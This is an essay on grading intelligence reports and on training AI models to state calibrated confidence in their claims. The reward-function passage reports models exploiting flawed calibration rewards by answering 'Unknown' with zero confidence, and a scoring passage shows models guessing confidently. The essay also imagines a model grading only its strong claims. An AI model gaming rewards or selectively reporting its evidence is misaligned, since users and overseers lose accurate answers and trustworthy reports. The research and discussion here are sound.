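| 5 | 38 | 31 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

The captains gave the number about twice the weight of the letter. One step down in information credibility lowered their estimate that a report was true by 15 points on average, and one step down in source reliability lowered it by 7. They considered a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1, 75 percent) twice as likely to be true as an improbable one from a completely reliable source (A5, 38 percent). In another test, they had to decide which of two camps the enemy would attack, based on one report with the better letter and another with the better number. They followed the report with the better number 72 percent of the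 time in the first session and 78 percent in the second.

This is sensible if the officer who assigned the number had already taken the source into account, and the averages suggest that the captains suspected this. They put the probability of an attack at 73 percent when shown a B with no number, and at 79 percent when shown a 2 with no letter. If the letter and number were separate pieces of evidence and the starting odds were even, B2 would imply a probability of about 91 percent, but the captains put it at 81 percent.

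Samet also asked the captains to imagine that a computer fault had erased one of a report's two ratings, and to estimate how likely each possible value of the missing rating was. Ten captains treated all six values as equally likely. The other 27 expected the ratings to match, so that a report from a C source would most often be rated 3. Of the 37 captains, 24 said they could not make the two judgements independently.

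The captains differed widely in how they interpreted the ratings. Some took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40 percent chance that the report was true, and others 80 percent. The range for "possibly true" was the same. Even "completely reliable" averaged only 86 percent. The captains did agree closely on the order of the 25 combinations, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two captains. The code therefore works fairly well for ranking reports but badly for telling a commander how likely an attack is, because the officer who writes "C3" may mean 40 percent and the analyst who reads it may assume 80.

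In an experiment published in 2025, Canadian defence researchers tested 74 working intelligence analysts, 52 of them Canadian and 22 British. They repeated the test with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants saw pairs of ratings without any report attached. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with those ratings would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

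Better letters and better numbers both raised the scores, and by nearly the same amount. That differs from Samet's result, perhaps because the captains were judging an attack on a camp and these participants had only the codes. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts favoured the better source each time, scoring A5 above E1, A3 above C1 and C5 above E3. When the researchers asked how accurate it was, analysts scored E1 above A5 and showed no clear preference in the other two pairs, where the ratings were closer together. Someone who wants to know whether a statement is true should therefore ask whether it is accurate, because asking whether it is trustworthy tends to produce an opinion of the source.

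The public's answers followed much the same pattern as the analysts', so professional experience made little difference to how people read the codes. But only 62 percent of the analysts said they were familiar with the two scales, so the experiment is a better guide to how an ordinary analyst reads B2 than to how a specialist in handling informants does.

The same experiment cast doubt on an earlier finding about conflicting ratings. In 2023, Mandel and colleagues reported that people who judged the same code twice were more consistent when its halves matched, as in A1 or E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 or E1. But judgements of A1 and E5 tend to fall near the ends of the scale, where the 2023 measure of inconsistency tends to give lower errors. The newer study used a measure with a slight bias in the opposite direction. On that measure, partly conflicting codes such as A3 and C1 had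 the lowest errors in both groups, and the same was true when the researchers rescored the 2023 data. Among the analysts, the matching codes had the highest errors.

A result that reverses when the scoring rule changes is weak evidence. A fairer comparison uses codes that people place near the middle of the scale. In the 2023 data, people were more consistent about C3 than about E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 was small enough to be chance. It is still unclear whether conflicting ratings confuse readers.

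### Objections to the wording

The definitions are part of the problem. A rating of 4 covers information on a subject when nothing else is known about it, but a rater could reasonably give that information a 6. C and D sources have both supplied valid information in the past, and differ only in how much the rater doubts them. The letter also combines honesty with competence, so an honest informant with poor eyesight and a liar with good eyesight could both be rated D.

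Samet pointed out a different fault in the top rating for information. The rating depends on confirmation, and a few sources may confirm one another's reports of something very unlikely. The NATO definition requires those sources to be independent, but the American army's label at the time was simply "Confirmed by other sources". An officer who didn't trace where the reports came from could give a 1 to circular reporting.

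Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue more broadly that such methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". A code like B2 looks like a measurement, and a reader can't see the guesses behind it. A poor letter grade also counts against every report from a source, so it can lead analysts to dismiss a correct warning along with the false alarms. If raters also let the letter worsen the number, as Baker's counts suggest they do, the warning is penalised twice.

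Irwin and Mandel want to replace rigid, all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines that depend on the context, including questions for analysts to ask themselves. The port clerk, for example, sees the dock's bookings every day but knows about the brigade only from a name on a form, so the clerk might rate a B for shipping but a D for troop movements, which a single letter can't express. The drawback of flexibility is that assessments by analysts who ask different questions are hard to compare, and a busy headquarters needs some way to sort its reports.

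### Replacing the scales

Icard proposes a smaller grid. Research suggests that people sort words such as "probable" and "doubtful" into positive and negative groups, and Mandel and colleagues found the same with the code. Readers treated A to C and 1 to 3 as good ratings, and D, E, 4 and 5 as bad ones. They mistakenly placed F and 6 in between, although these mean that a source or report cannot be judged, not that it is mediocre.

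Icard's grid has three rows for the source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) and three columns for the content (true, indeterminate or false). Each cell describes a kind of message. For example, false content from an honest source is misinformation, and true content from an imprecise source is an omission. If a dishonest source says something true while believing it to be false, the message is a "subjective lie". These descriptions are easier to understand than a rating like C4 and, unlike the Admiralty Code, they distinguish mistakes from deception.

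But an officer who knew whether the content was true would not need to rate it. Icard therefore adds a formal logic that starts from the information's credibility and adjusts it up or down according to the source's letter, much as Samet's captains did. The order of the nine cells is also debatable. Icard ranks a false report from an honest source above a true report from a dishonest one, because the dishonest source meant to deceive. That is a good reason to keep using the honest informant, but a commander who needs to know whether a bridge is standing is better served by the dishonest source's true report.

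The other main proposal is to state a probability. Ringel and colleagues were exploring this in 1969, after finding that intelligence students largely agreed on which messages in a set were most important. Samet went further and recommended giving a single figure for how likely a report is to be true, based on all the evidence, including the source's record. "The probability of an attack tomorrow is 70 percent" leaves much less room for interpretation than "C2". In a study by Johnson that Icard cites, officers took "probable" to mean anything from 10 to 99 percent. Samet also quotes a 1970 letter in which NATO's military analysts argued for numbers because they suit computers and need no translation, but NATO kept the letter-and-digit grades.

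A number makes the writer's judgment less ambiguous to the reader, but the judgment can still be wrong. Samet recognized that the figures would have to be well calibrated, and doubted that officers could achieve this without training and feedback. Feedback is scarce in intelligence work. The service may learn on 9 May whether the ship came, but never learn where the fuel went.

### Why two scales may still be worth having

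Several combinations in Samet's table have the same average probability but call for different action. The captains gave both B4 and D3 a 48 percent chance of being true. With B4, a usually reliable source has reported something doubtful, so the obvious step is to ask the source how it knows. With D3, a poor source has reported something plausible, and more questions to the same source are unlikely to settle it, so the officer should look for another source. An analyst who saw only "48 percent" couldn't tell which step to take.

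Separate ratings also make it easier to correct the record. If the service discovers that the port clerk has been working for the other side, it can find and regrade everything the clerk supplied, provided it kept the letter and the source's code name with each report. A single probability is harder to correct because it doesn't show how much the clerk's word contributed. The 81 percent for the report about the ship means odds of roughly 4.3 to 1. If the clerk's word multiplied the odds by 4, removing it leaves a probability of about 52 percent, but if it multiplied them by only 1.5, removing it leaves 74 percent. In the Curveball case, analysts failed to make this kind of correction and went on using a report from a source whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already called a fabricator.

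Samet accepted part of this argument. Under the single-number proposal, the service would still keep a record of each source's reliability, update it as reports proved true or false, and perhaps keep separate records for different subjects. Managers would use those records to decide whom to ask, and analysts would rely on them when they knew nothing else about a report. The remaining disagreement is over what a report should show the analyst. There is no obvious reason to choose between a letter grade and a single number, since a report could include the source's letter, a short note on what other evidence supports or contradicts the information, and a probability that takes account of both.

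Two people could also split the rating. The officer who knows the clerk would assign the letter, and someone at headquarters who hasn't seen the letter would assign the number from the other evidence. This would keep the letter from influencing the number, which the written rule has failed to do, but it would take more staff and time than Ringel's officers had.

It is harder to say whether any version of the code predicts whether a report is true. Baker and colleagues counted the ratings that officers gave, while Samet and the Canadian researchers asked people what the ratings meant to them. None of them checked how many of a set of B2 reports were true. A service with good archives could do this by taking old reports now known to be true or false and comparing the share that were true under each rating. It could then replace "usually reliable" with the measured figure.

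## Designing a grade for an assistant's claim

The Admiralty Code assumes that whoever rates a report knows who supplied it. An assistant's answer has no obvious source. Suppose an assistant tells a voter in Alder County that postal ballots are due by 5 p.m. and cites the clerk's 2026 notice. A letter for source reliability could apply to the model that generated the sentence, the notice, or the officials who wrote the notice. The model can garble a correct notice, the notice can be out of date, and the officials can print the wrong time.

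Federal News Network reported that in December 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, issued a new standard for citing public and commercial information. The standard covers generative AI. According to Pangea Research, it treats AI tools as sources, so analysts have to record enough about a tool, such as its version and settings, for a reader to judge its output. If a data provider did not create the data, the citation also has to show who did and what has changed since. Both rules suit an assistant's claim. The checker should record the model that made the claim, but grade the document and the people behind it.

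### Why one letter for a model means little

Each claim needs its own grade, even though grading the model would be simpler, because a model's accuracy can vary widely within one subject. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on the rules for shipping dangerous goods by sea. On one section of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.8 percent and human practitioners scored 83.8 percent. The same model had trouble with stowage codes, with the rules on keeping certain goods apart, and with recalling regulations. According to the study, even the best model was weakest where errors are most dangerous. A high grade based on the section where the model did well would badly mislead someone deciding which goods to load next to each other.

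An average wouldn't solve this, because it depends on what people ask. Suppose a model gets 96 percent of simple lookups right and 60 percent of stowage questions. Its average is 92 percent if nine questions in ten are lookups, but 64 percent if nine in ten are about stowage.

Counting correct answers also gives easy and difficult claims the same credit. Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues point out in *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation* that an informant who correctly reports that a man is in a café scores as well as one who correctly reports that an army is about to invade.

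Each new version of an assistant would start again at F, the Admiralty Code's letter for a source without a track record. Ulicny and colleagues find this rule unreasonable when most sources are new, because analysts can't conclude anything from reports that are all rated F6. A user can reasonably expect a new version to resemble the old one, but that is a guess.

Documents are easier to grade because anyone can open them, but their grades also have to depend on the subject. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which examines the citations of assistants with web search, gives each type of source a score for each subject. For programming, developer forums get a 5 because other programmers test the answers, official documentation gets a 4 because it may lag behind practice, and personal blogs get a 2. For education, ministries and accreditation agencies get a 5 and journalism gets a 3. Scoring a whole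 type is crude, since a careless forum answer gets the same 5 as a careful one.

### Five entries and how to check them

An evidence grade is a label that states the provenance, support and corroboration of an assistant's claim in a form a user can check. For example, a user can find out in a minute whether "The notice appeared on 1 September 2026" is right. The grade proposed here has five entries that a user can check in the same way. A rating such as "B2" doesn't qualify, because it stands for "usually reliable" and "probably true", which are opinions a user can't verify.

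| Entry | What it states | Check that would expose a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Memory, document, calculation or inference | Read the session log, redo the calculation, or look for other conclusions that fit the same facts |
| Document reliability | Who published it, how they know, and what interest they have | Search for what others report about the publisher, and ask whether it decided, recorded or witnessed the matter |
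| Citation support | Full, partial, none or contrary, with the relevant passage | Find the passage in the document and compare it with the claim |
| Independent origins | A number, with the name of each origin | Follow every citation back, looking for agency credits, shared sentences and shared errors |
| Date | When the information was current, and when the assistant read it | Look for a date in the document and for a newer version |

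The software around the model should fill in the provenance entry from the activity log, rather than have the model generate it. If the log shows that the assistant opened no page, the entry "document" is false. If the assistant did open a page, the log can't show whether the model relied on its memory instead. That matters less than it seems, because the user can still check whether the page supports the claim.

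The entry for document reliability borrows from ODNI's directive ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The directive calls for a "source descriptor", a short note on anything that affects a source's quality, such as its access, motives, expertise or age. A note can express objections that a letter grade can't. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers left 77 comments on web sources they had flagged. They complained of partisan sources and opinion pieces, and several wanted the primary source. One reviewer called a politician respected but objected to his article because he cited no sources, an objection that a good letter grade for the politician would have hidden.

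For citation support, a useful rule in the directive is to cite the most original source that gives the information in a usable form. The source's relevance should be clear to a reader who opens it, and if it isn't, the analyst must explain the connection. Quoting the relevant passage in the grade will usually make the connection clear.

The number of independent origins replaces the Admiralty Code's "confirmed" and "probably true". Ulicny and colleagues describe a similar military data format, whose top three ratings mean confirmation by three, two or one independent sources. The count is easy to get wrong because copies can look like independent sources. *C009 — ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026), a page from an online claim-checking project, rates a claim about an American intelligence directive "almost certain", partly because multiple sources reproduce the directive's scale.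 The claim is correct, but all those sources copied the directive, so the right entry is one origin, with the directive itself cited.

ICD 206 requires a source's publication date, or the access date if an online source is undated. It also calls for a note when the information is much older than the publication. Analysts must keep a copy of any source that can change, such as a web page, for at least a year. If an assistant saved a copy of each page it cited, users could check a grade even after the page had changed.

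### Three claims graded in full

Suppose an assistant gives a voter three claims about Alder County on 20 October 2026. All the details are invented.

| Entry | "The county introduced postal voting in 2018" | "Ballots for the November 2026 election are due by 5 p.m. on election day" | "Turnout in 2024 was 71 percent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Memory | Document | Document |
| Document reliability | No document | The clerk's notice; the clerk administers the deadline | Five news sites that copied an agency story; the agency interviewed the clerk |
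| Citation support | None | Full: "must reach this office by 5 p.m. on November 3" | Full in all five articles |
| Independent origins | 0 | 1: the clerk | 1: the clerk's interview with the agency |
| Date | Unknown | Published 1 September 2026, read 20 October 2026 | Published 6 November 2024, read 20 October 2026 |

The claim about 2018 gets a zero because nobody can trace it to an origin, however often the model repeats it. The claim may still be true. If the assistant had marked the provenance as "document" and linked to the county's website, the voter would look for the year on that page and not find it. If the page did contain the year, the claim would deserve a better grade, even if the model had produced it from memory and the software had found the page afterwards.

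The deadline needs only one origin, the clerk. The date is the entry most likely to be wrong. An assistant could cite the 2024 notice and label it current, and the quoted passage would still match the document. The voter can catch this error by opening the notice and then checking the clerk's website for a later one.

A careless assistant would enter five origins for the turnout figure. Three of the articles credit the agency, and the other two repeat its opening sentence word for word, so a voter who opened them would change the five to a one. The 71 percent could also be preliminary, because the agency published its story the day after the election, when officials may not have finished counting. The certified result would show whether the figure is right.

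The citations fully support both the deadline and the turnout figure, and each has one origin. A badge reading "supported" would make them look equally reliable, although the voter can rely on one and should look up the other.

### Words, letters or probabilities

The five entries describe the evidence for a claim but not how likely the claim is to be true. Intelligence agencies have argued for decades about how to express that likelihood.

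In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording. One had been thinking of 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest were in between.

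Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied a few phrases to ranges of probability. Many agencies' analysts ignored or mocked it, but the idea survived. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive known as ICD 203, prescribes seven bands, each with two permitted wordings, and discourages analysts from mixing the two sets. The same words don't always have the same meaning in both schemes:

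| Wording | Kent | ODNI |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% |
| Highly probable | 87–99% | 80–95% |
| Probable | 63–87% | 55–80% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% |

Kent's chart also had gaps. An analyst who put the chance of an attack at 15 percent had no phrase for it, because "almost certainly not" ended at 12 percent and "probably not" began at 20.

Kent called the chart's opponents "poets" and its supporters "mathematicians". The poets' best argument was that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. Kent deplored this but accepted that it was true. He also thought it impractical to print the chart in every estimate, since analysts kept adopting new synonyms. An assistant can avoid that difficulty by showing "probable (55–80%)" every time it uses the word.

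*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a trial of percentages and letter grades that the Defense Intelligence Agency began in January 1976. Selected reports gave a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid, and an A, B or C for the analyst's confidence in the source material. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied. Most of them favoured the percentages but showed "little enthusiasm" for the letters. In July the agency adopted percentages for all major judgments in one series of reports and dropped the letters.

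Only 17 percent of the readers replied, and the survey measured what they liked, not whether they understood the reports better. The percentages were used for only a few years. Officials who had pushed for them left, and some analysts warned that a figure could make a hunch look precise. One former analyst told Marchio that the agency had never consistently tracked how accurate its judgments were, which percentages would have made possible.

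The case for numbers is stronger for assistants than it was for analysts, because an assistant makes enough claims that its calibration can be checked quickly. A probability with a word beside it is therefore better than a letter, provided training can make the model's probabilities well calibrated. But the probability should accompany the five entries, not replace them, because a user can't check "80 percent" from a single claim.

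### One scale or several

ICD 203 separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgment is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50 percent, but only the first has good evidence for it. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

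A confidence level is little help without an explanation. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In an evidence grade, the five entries provide the explanation. If one claim gets 70 percent based on memory and another gets 70 percent based on two independent witnesses, the user should be equally confident in both for now, but can tell from the entries where to look for better evidence on each.

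Separate entries may also avoid a weakness of the Admiralty Code, though nobody has tested whether they do. Users of the code tend to give a source and its report matching ratings. It is easy to follow a B with a 2 because both are second on their scales. A date and a number of origins have no matching positions, so a rater has to work out each one.

However, people may fill in a longer form less consistently. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) had evaluators score analytic reports against ICD 203's nine standards of good analysis. The evaluators' scores were at least fairly consistent with one another, and basic training improved their consistency and their agreement with experts. But the results depended a good deal on how the researchers combined the separate scores into one. This is a reason to keep the five entries separate, or at least to publish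 the formula for combining them.

### Every claim or only the important ones

NATO's standard, which Ulicny and colleagues quote, calls for rating each item in a report separately where possible. ICD 203 calls for an account of uncertainty only for "major" judgments. An assistant could easily produce too many grades. Google's AI overviews contained about 13 claims each in Xu and colleagues' study, so five entries per claim would add about 65 entries to a short summary.

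Letting the model choose which claims to grade is risky, because it could grade its well-supported claims and leave the weak ones unmarked. It makes more sense for the software to grade every claim it can identify, show the grades only on request, and put a visible mark on claims that have no document behind them. In the Alder County answer, the voter would see a mark on the 2018 claim, ignore it, and open the grade for the deadline.

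### Systems that already rate sources

Search engines have scored documents automatically for decades. Google's PageRank scores a page by the links that lead to it. Ulicny and colleagues note that this gave CNN and Wikipedia very high scores and obscure blogs very low ones. But links measure prominence, so a reliable document that few websites link to, such as a county clerk's notice, can score low.

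Some newer retrieval systems try to estimate reliability directly. Jeongyeon Hwang and colleagues described one, RA-RAG, in 2024. It puts the same factual questions to many sources, gives more weight to those that agree with the majority, and recalculates the majority with the new weights until the weights stop changing. To answer a user, it consults relevant sources with high weights and takes a weighted vote. Nobody has to label the sources in advance, but the method depends on the sources being independent. If four websites regularly copy a radio station, the five will keep agreeing with one another, so their weights will rise and the weight of a clerk who disagrees with them will fall.

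Wikipedia's editors rate sources by discussion. Their list of "perennial sources" covers publications they have argued about repeatedly. It rates them from "generally reliable" down to "deprecated" and links to the arguments. Some ratings depend on the subject. Fox News, for example, has a lower rating for politics and science than for other news. The links make this the easiest of these systems to check, but the list leaves out most of the web, including the websites of nearly all local offices.

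Companies sell ratings too. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owner. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission two months later, accused NewsGuard of taking part in censorship. The company replied that it applies the same criteria to sites of every political leaning. In 2023 Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they largely agreed, so any one rater's quirks are unlikely to explain its scores, though all the raters could share a bias. A score for a whole site is also weak evidence about a single article, so it belongs in the entry for document reliability and can't replace the other four entries.

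A language model could rate sites more cheaply, but Yang and Menczer (2023) caution against relying on models alone. They found that models lack information about less popular sources, the ones users most need help with, and that political bias in the models' ratings could deepen echo chambers. A source's reliability also changes, for instance when a newspaper gets a new owner. In a US Army report, Chandrasekaran, Zaroukian and colleagues write that little is known about how well models detect such changes.

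Before a model can grade a source, it has to find the source in the text. Vincent, Shi and Fang tested 13 models on this task at Santa Clara University, using 43 news stories (*LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, 2026). Trained students had marked 645 statements in the stories that the reporters could not have included without a source. For each statement, they recorded the source's type, name and title, and any "source justification", the text that explains why the source is in the story, such as what the person saw or lived through.

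Only three models found at least 80 percent of the statements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most, at 83.7 percent. Models did well on statements marked by quotation marks or "according to", but several missed a sentence beginning "Several of them said". They identified the type of source correctly 88 to 93 percent of the time. The type scores seem to cover only the statements a model had found. Claude 4 Sonnet found 77 percent of the statements and scored 91 percent on type, so it probably found and correctly classified about 70 percent of all statements.

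The models did worst on source justification, where the top score was 56 percent. In one story, The New York Times based a statement on an email it had seen. The report compares three models' answers for that statement, and all three left the justification blank. An evidence grade needs the justification more than the source's name or title, because the justification shows how the source knows.

Current assistants would probably score higher. The newest models tested date from 2025, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning. The boundaries of a justification are also unclear, and even the students agreed on justifications less than on the other labels. But the benchmark measured only whether models could label sources, and it is harder to judge how reliable those sources are.

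No published trial appears to have put Admiralty-style grades on a model's claims and counted how many under each grade were true. The five-part grade is also untested. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI in intelligence work, looked for systems that met a similar standard: a traceable source for every claim, calibrated confidence, open reporting of disagreement between sources, and review by a human analyst. It found none that fully did. In one evaluation it describes, models could draft structured reports in the early stages of an investigation, but no model's report on a complex question, such as who was behind a cyberattack, was good enough for analysts.

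## Training a model to grade its own claims

An evidence grade needs a probability that the claim is true and a description of the evidence for it. Few users will work these out for every sentence, so it would help if the model wrote the grade along with the answer. Developers can train a model to do this by rewarding accurate grades. Ordinary training rewards confident answers, even when the model has no good basis for them.

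### Why ordinary training encourages guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

The researchers trace such answers to both stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from millions of examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen a date often enough can only produce a plausible one. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues proved that the rate of false answers after this stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of them wrong, even if the text contains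 no errors.

Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Human raters also often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and training on their ratings passes that preference on to the model.

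Exams for people sometimes deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and a blank earns zero, then answering with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. Answering therefore beats leaving a blank only when p is above L ÷ (1 + L), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 75 percent for 3 and 90 percent for 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust. When they tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero. They point out that the models would have done better by declining every question.

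This kind of penalty only shows whether the model estimates its chance of being right as above or below one threshold. A voter deciding whether to look up a ballot deadline would learn more from the model's actual estimate.

### A reward for honest probabilities

In 2022 Stephanie Lin and two colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence by giving it examples in which the stated confidence was its measured accuracy. Recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning. The training software has a model answer the same question several times, scores each answer with a number called a reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with higher rewards more likely.

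Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a stated confidence q between 0 and 1. The software then computes:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is:

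p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest reward, p², by reporting the true probability. The table shows the reward for different reports when an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
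| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

The reward also favours the answer the model thinks is more likely. If a model gives a 5 p.m. deadline a 60 percent chance and an 8 p.m. deadline a 30 percent chance, and reports those chances honestly, answering 5 p.m. earns an average reward of 0.36 and answering 8 p.m. earns 0.09.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) relates such rewards to exam penalties. If the same question appeared on many exams, each with a different penalty for wrong answers and so a different threshold for answering, a model that states 0.7 confidence would answer on every exam with a threshold below 0.7 and leave the rest blank. A model that overstates its confidence would also answer where the penalty is too high for its chance of being right,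 and one that understates it would leave blanks where answering would raise its expected score. RLCR's reward is a weighted average of the scores on all these exams.

### Why the penalty needs a limit

Some earlier methods rewarded only calibration, which amounts to dropping the first c from the formula. A model that had a 70 percent chance of being right and reported 70 percent confidence would then earn −0.21 on average. It could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated but useless to the reader.

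Adding a point for a right answer removes the incentive to give a wrong answer on purpose only if the penalty for miscalibration is small enough. Suppose the developer replaces RLCR's squared gap with a logarithm, another standard way to score forecasts, so that a right answer with stated confidence q earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). A model that states 10 percent then earns −1.30 if it is right and −0.11 if it is wrong, so it would score higher by making sure its answer was wrong. With RLCR, the same model earns 0.19 if right and −0.01 if wrong.

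Giving more points for a right answer doesn't solve the problem, because the logarithmic penalty for being right grows without limit as stated confidence approaches zero. Damani and colleagues therefore require a penalty that has a maximum and a reward for right answers large enough to outweigh it. Doubling RLCR's squared penalty still leaves it with a maximum, but honest answers then earn less than deliberately wrong ones whenever the chance of being right is below 50 percent.

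Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit such flaws. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on several sets of questions, using different rewards. The table shows its accuracy in percent on HotpotQA-Modified, whose questions come with documents that may not contain the answer, and on the easy problems in DeepMath, a mathematics set.

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
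|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| 1 − (1 − q)² (RLCR) | −q² | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 + 0.19 ln q | 0.19 ln(1 − q) | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 |
| −(1 − q)² | −q² | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The doubled penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones. The larger drop on hard questions is expected, because giving up improves a model's average score only when its chance of success is low. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. The weakened logarithm in the fifth row caused no harm. It is safe as long as the stated confidence stays above about half a percent, so a developer using a logarithm can forbid more extreme values.

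The theory predicts which rewards are dangerous better than it predicts how much harm they do. On another mathematics set, BigMath, the full logarithm lowered accuracy on hard problems only from 32.3 to 27.5 percent. One reward that met all the conditions for honesty still left accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems at 33.1 percent, compared with 53.1 percent from rewarding correctness alone.

Developers can also choose whether to penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. RLCR penalises a confidence report equally whether it is 20 points too high or 20 points too low. Tan and colleagues built rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily, and models trained with them tended to be less overconfident. Such rewards would suit an assistant that answers questions about medicines, where an overstated 95 percent may do more harm than an understated 70 percent.

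### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the model received eight paragraphs per question. The researchers removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, obscure facts, science, mathematics and common sense.

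The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
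| Correctness only, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correctness made the model better at HotpotQA but left it badly overconfident, and worsened its calibration on other subjects. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one point. The third row is the fairest comparison, because the model in the second row had never practised stating its confidence. RLCR has a much smaller calibration advantage over using a second model trained to judge the first one's answers, but it needs only one model.

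When the researchers trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reduced calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

If only one of several answers can be right, the model's confidence in them should add up to no more than 100 percent. If a user asks the same question twice and gets "5 p.m., 80 percent" and "8 p.m., 70 percent," at least one of the percentages is too high. On HotpotQA the sums were close to 100 percent, but on other subjects they were often higher.

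### A score for every sentence

HotpotQA answers are a few words long, but an assistant may write several paragraphs containing dozens of claims. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. During training, a fact-checking model also scored each sentence from 0 to 10, after reading Wikipedia pages or Google results about the subject. The closer the two scores were, the higher the reward.

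The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions about people, places and things that had come up in real conversations with chatbots. In one test, the models scored the sentences of a finished text. Llama's calibration error was 2.5 percentage points on new questions of the same kind, 4.2 on biographies and 6.2 on a third set covering films, cities and companies. The best earlier method, which generates several answers and measures how well they agree, had errors of 21.5 to 29.5 points and took about 20 times as long. When Llama wrote the text as well as the scores, its errors were 5.1 to 11.1 points.

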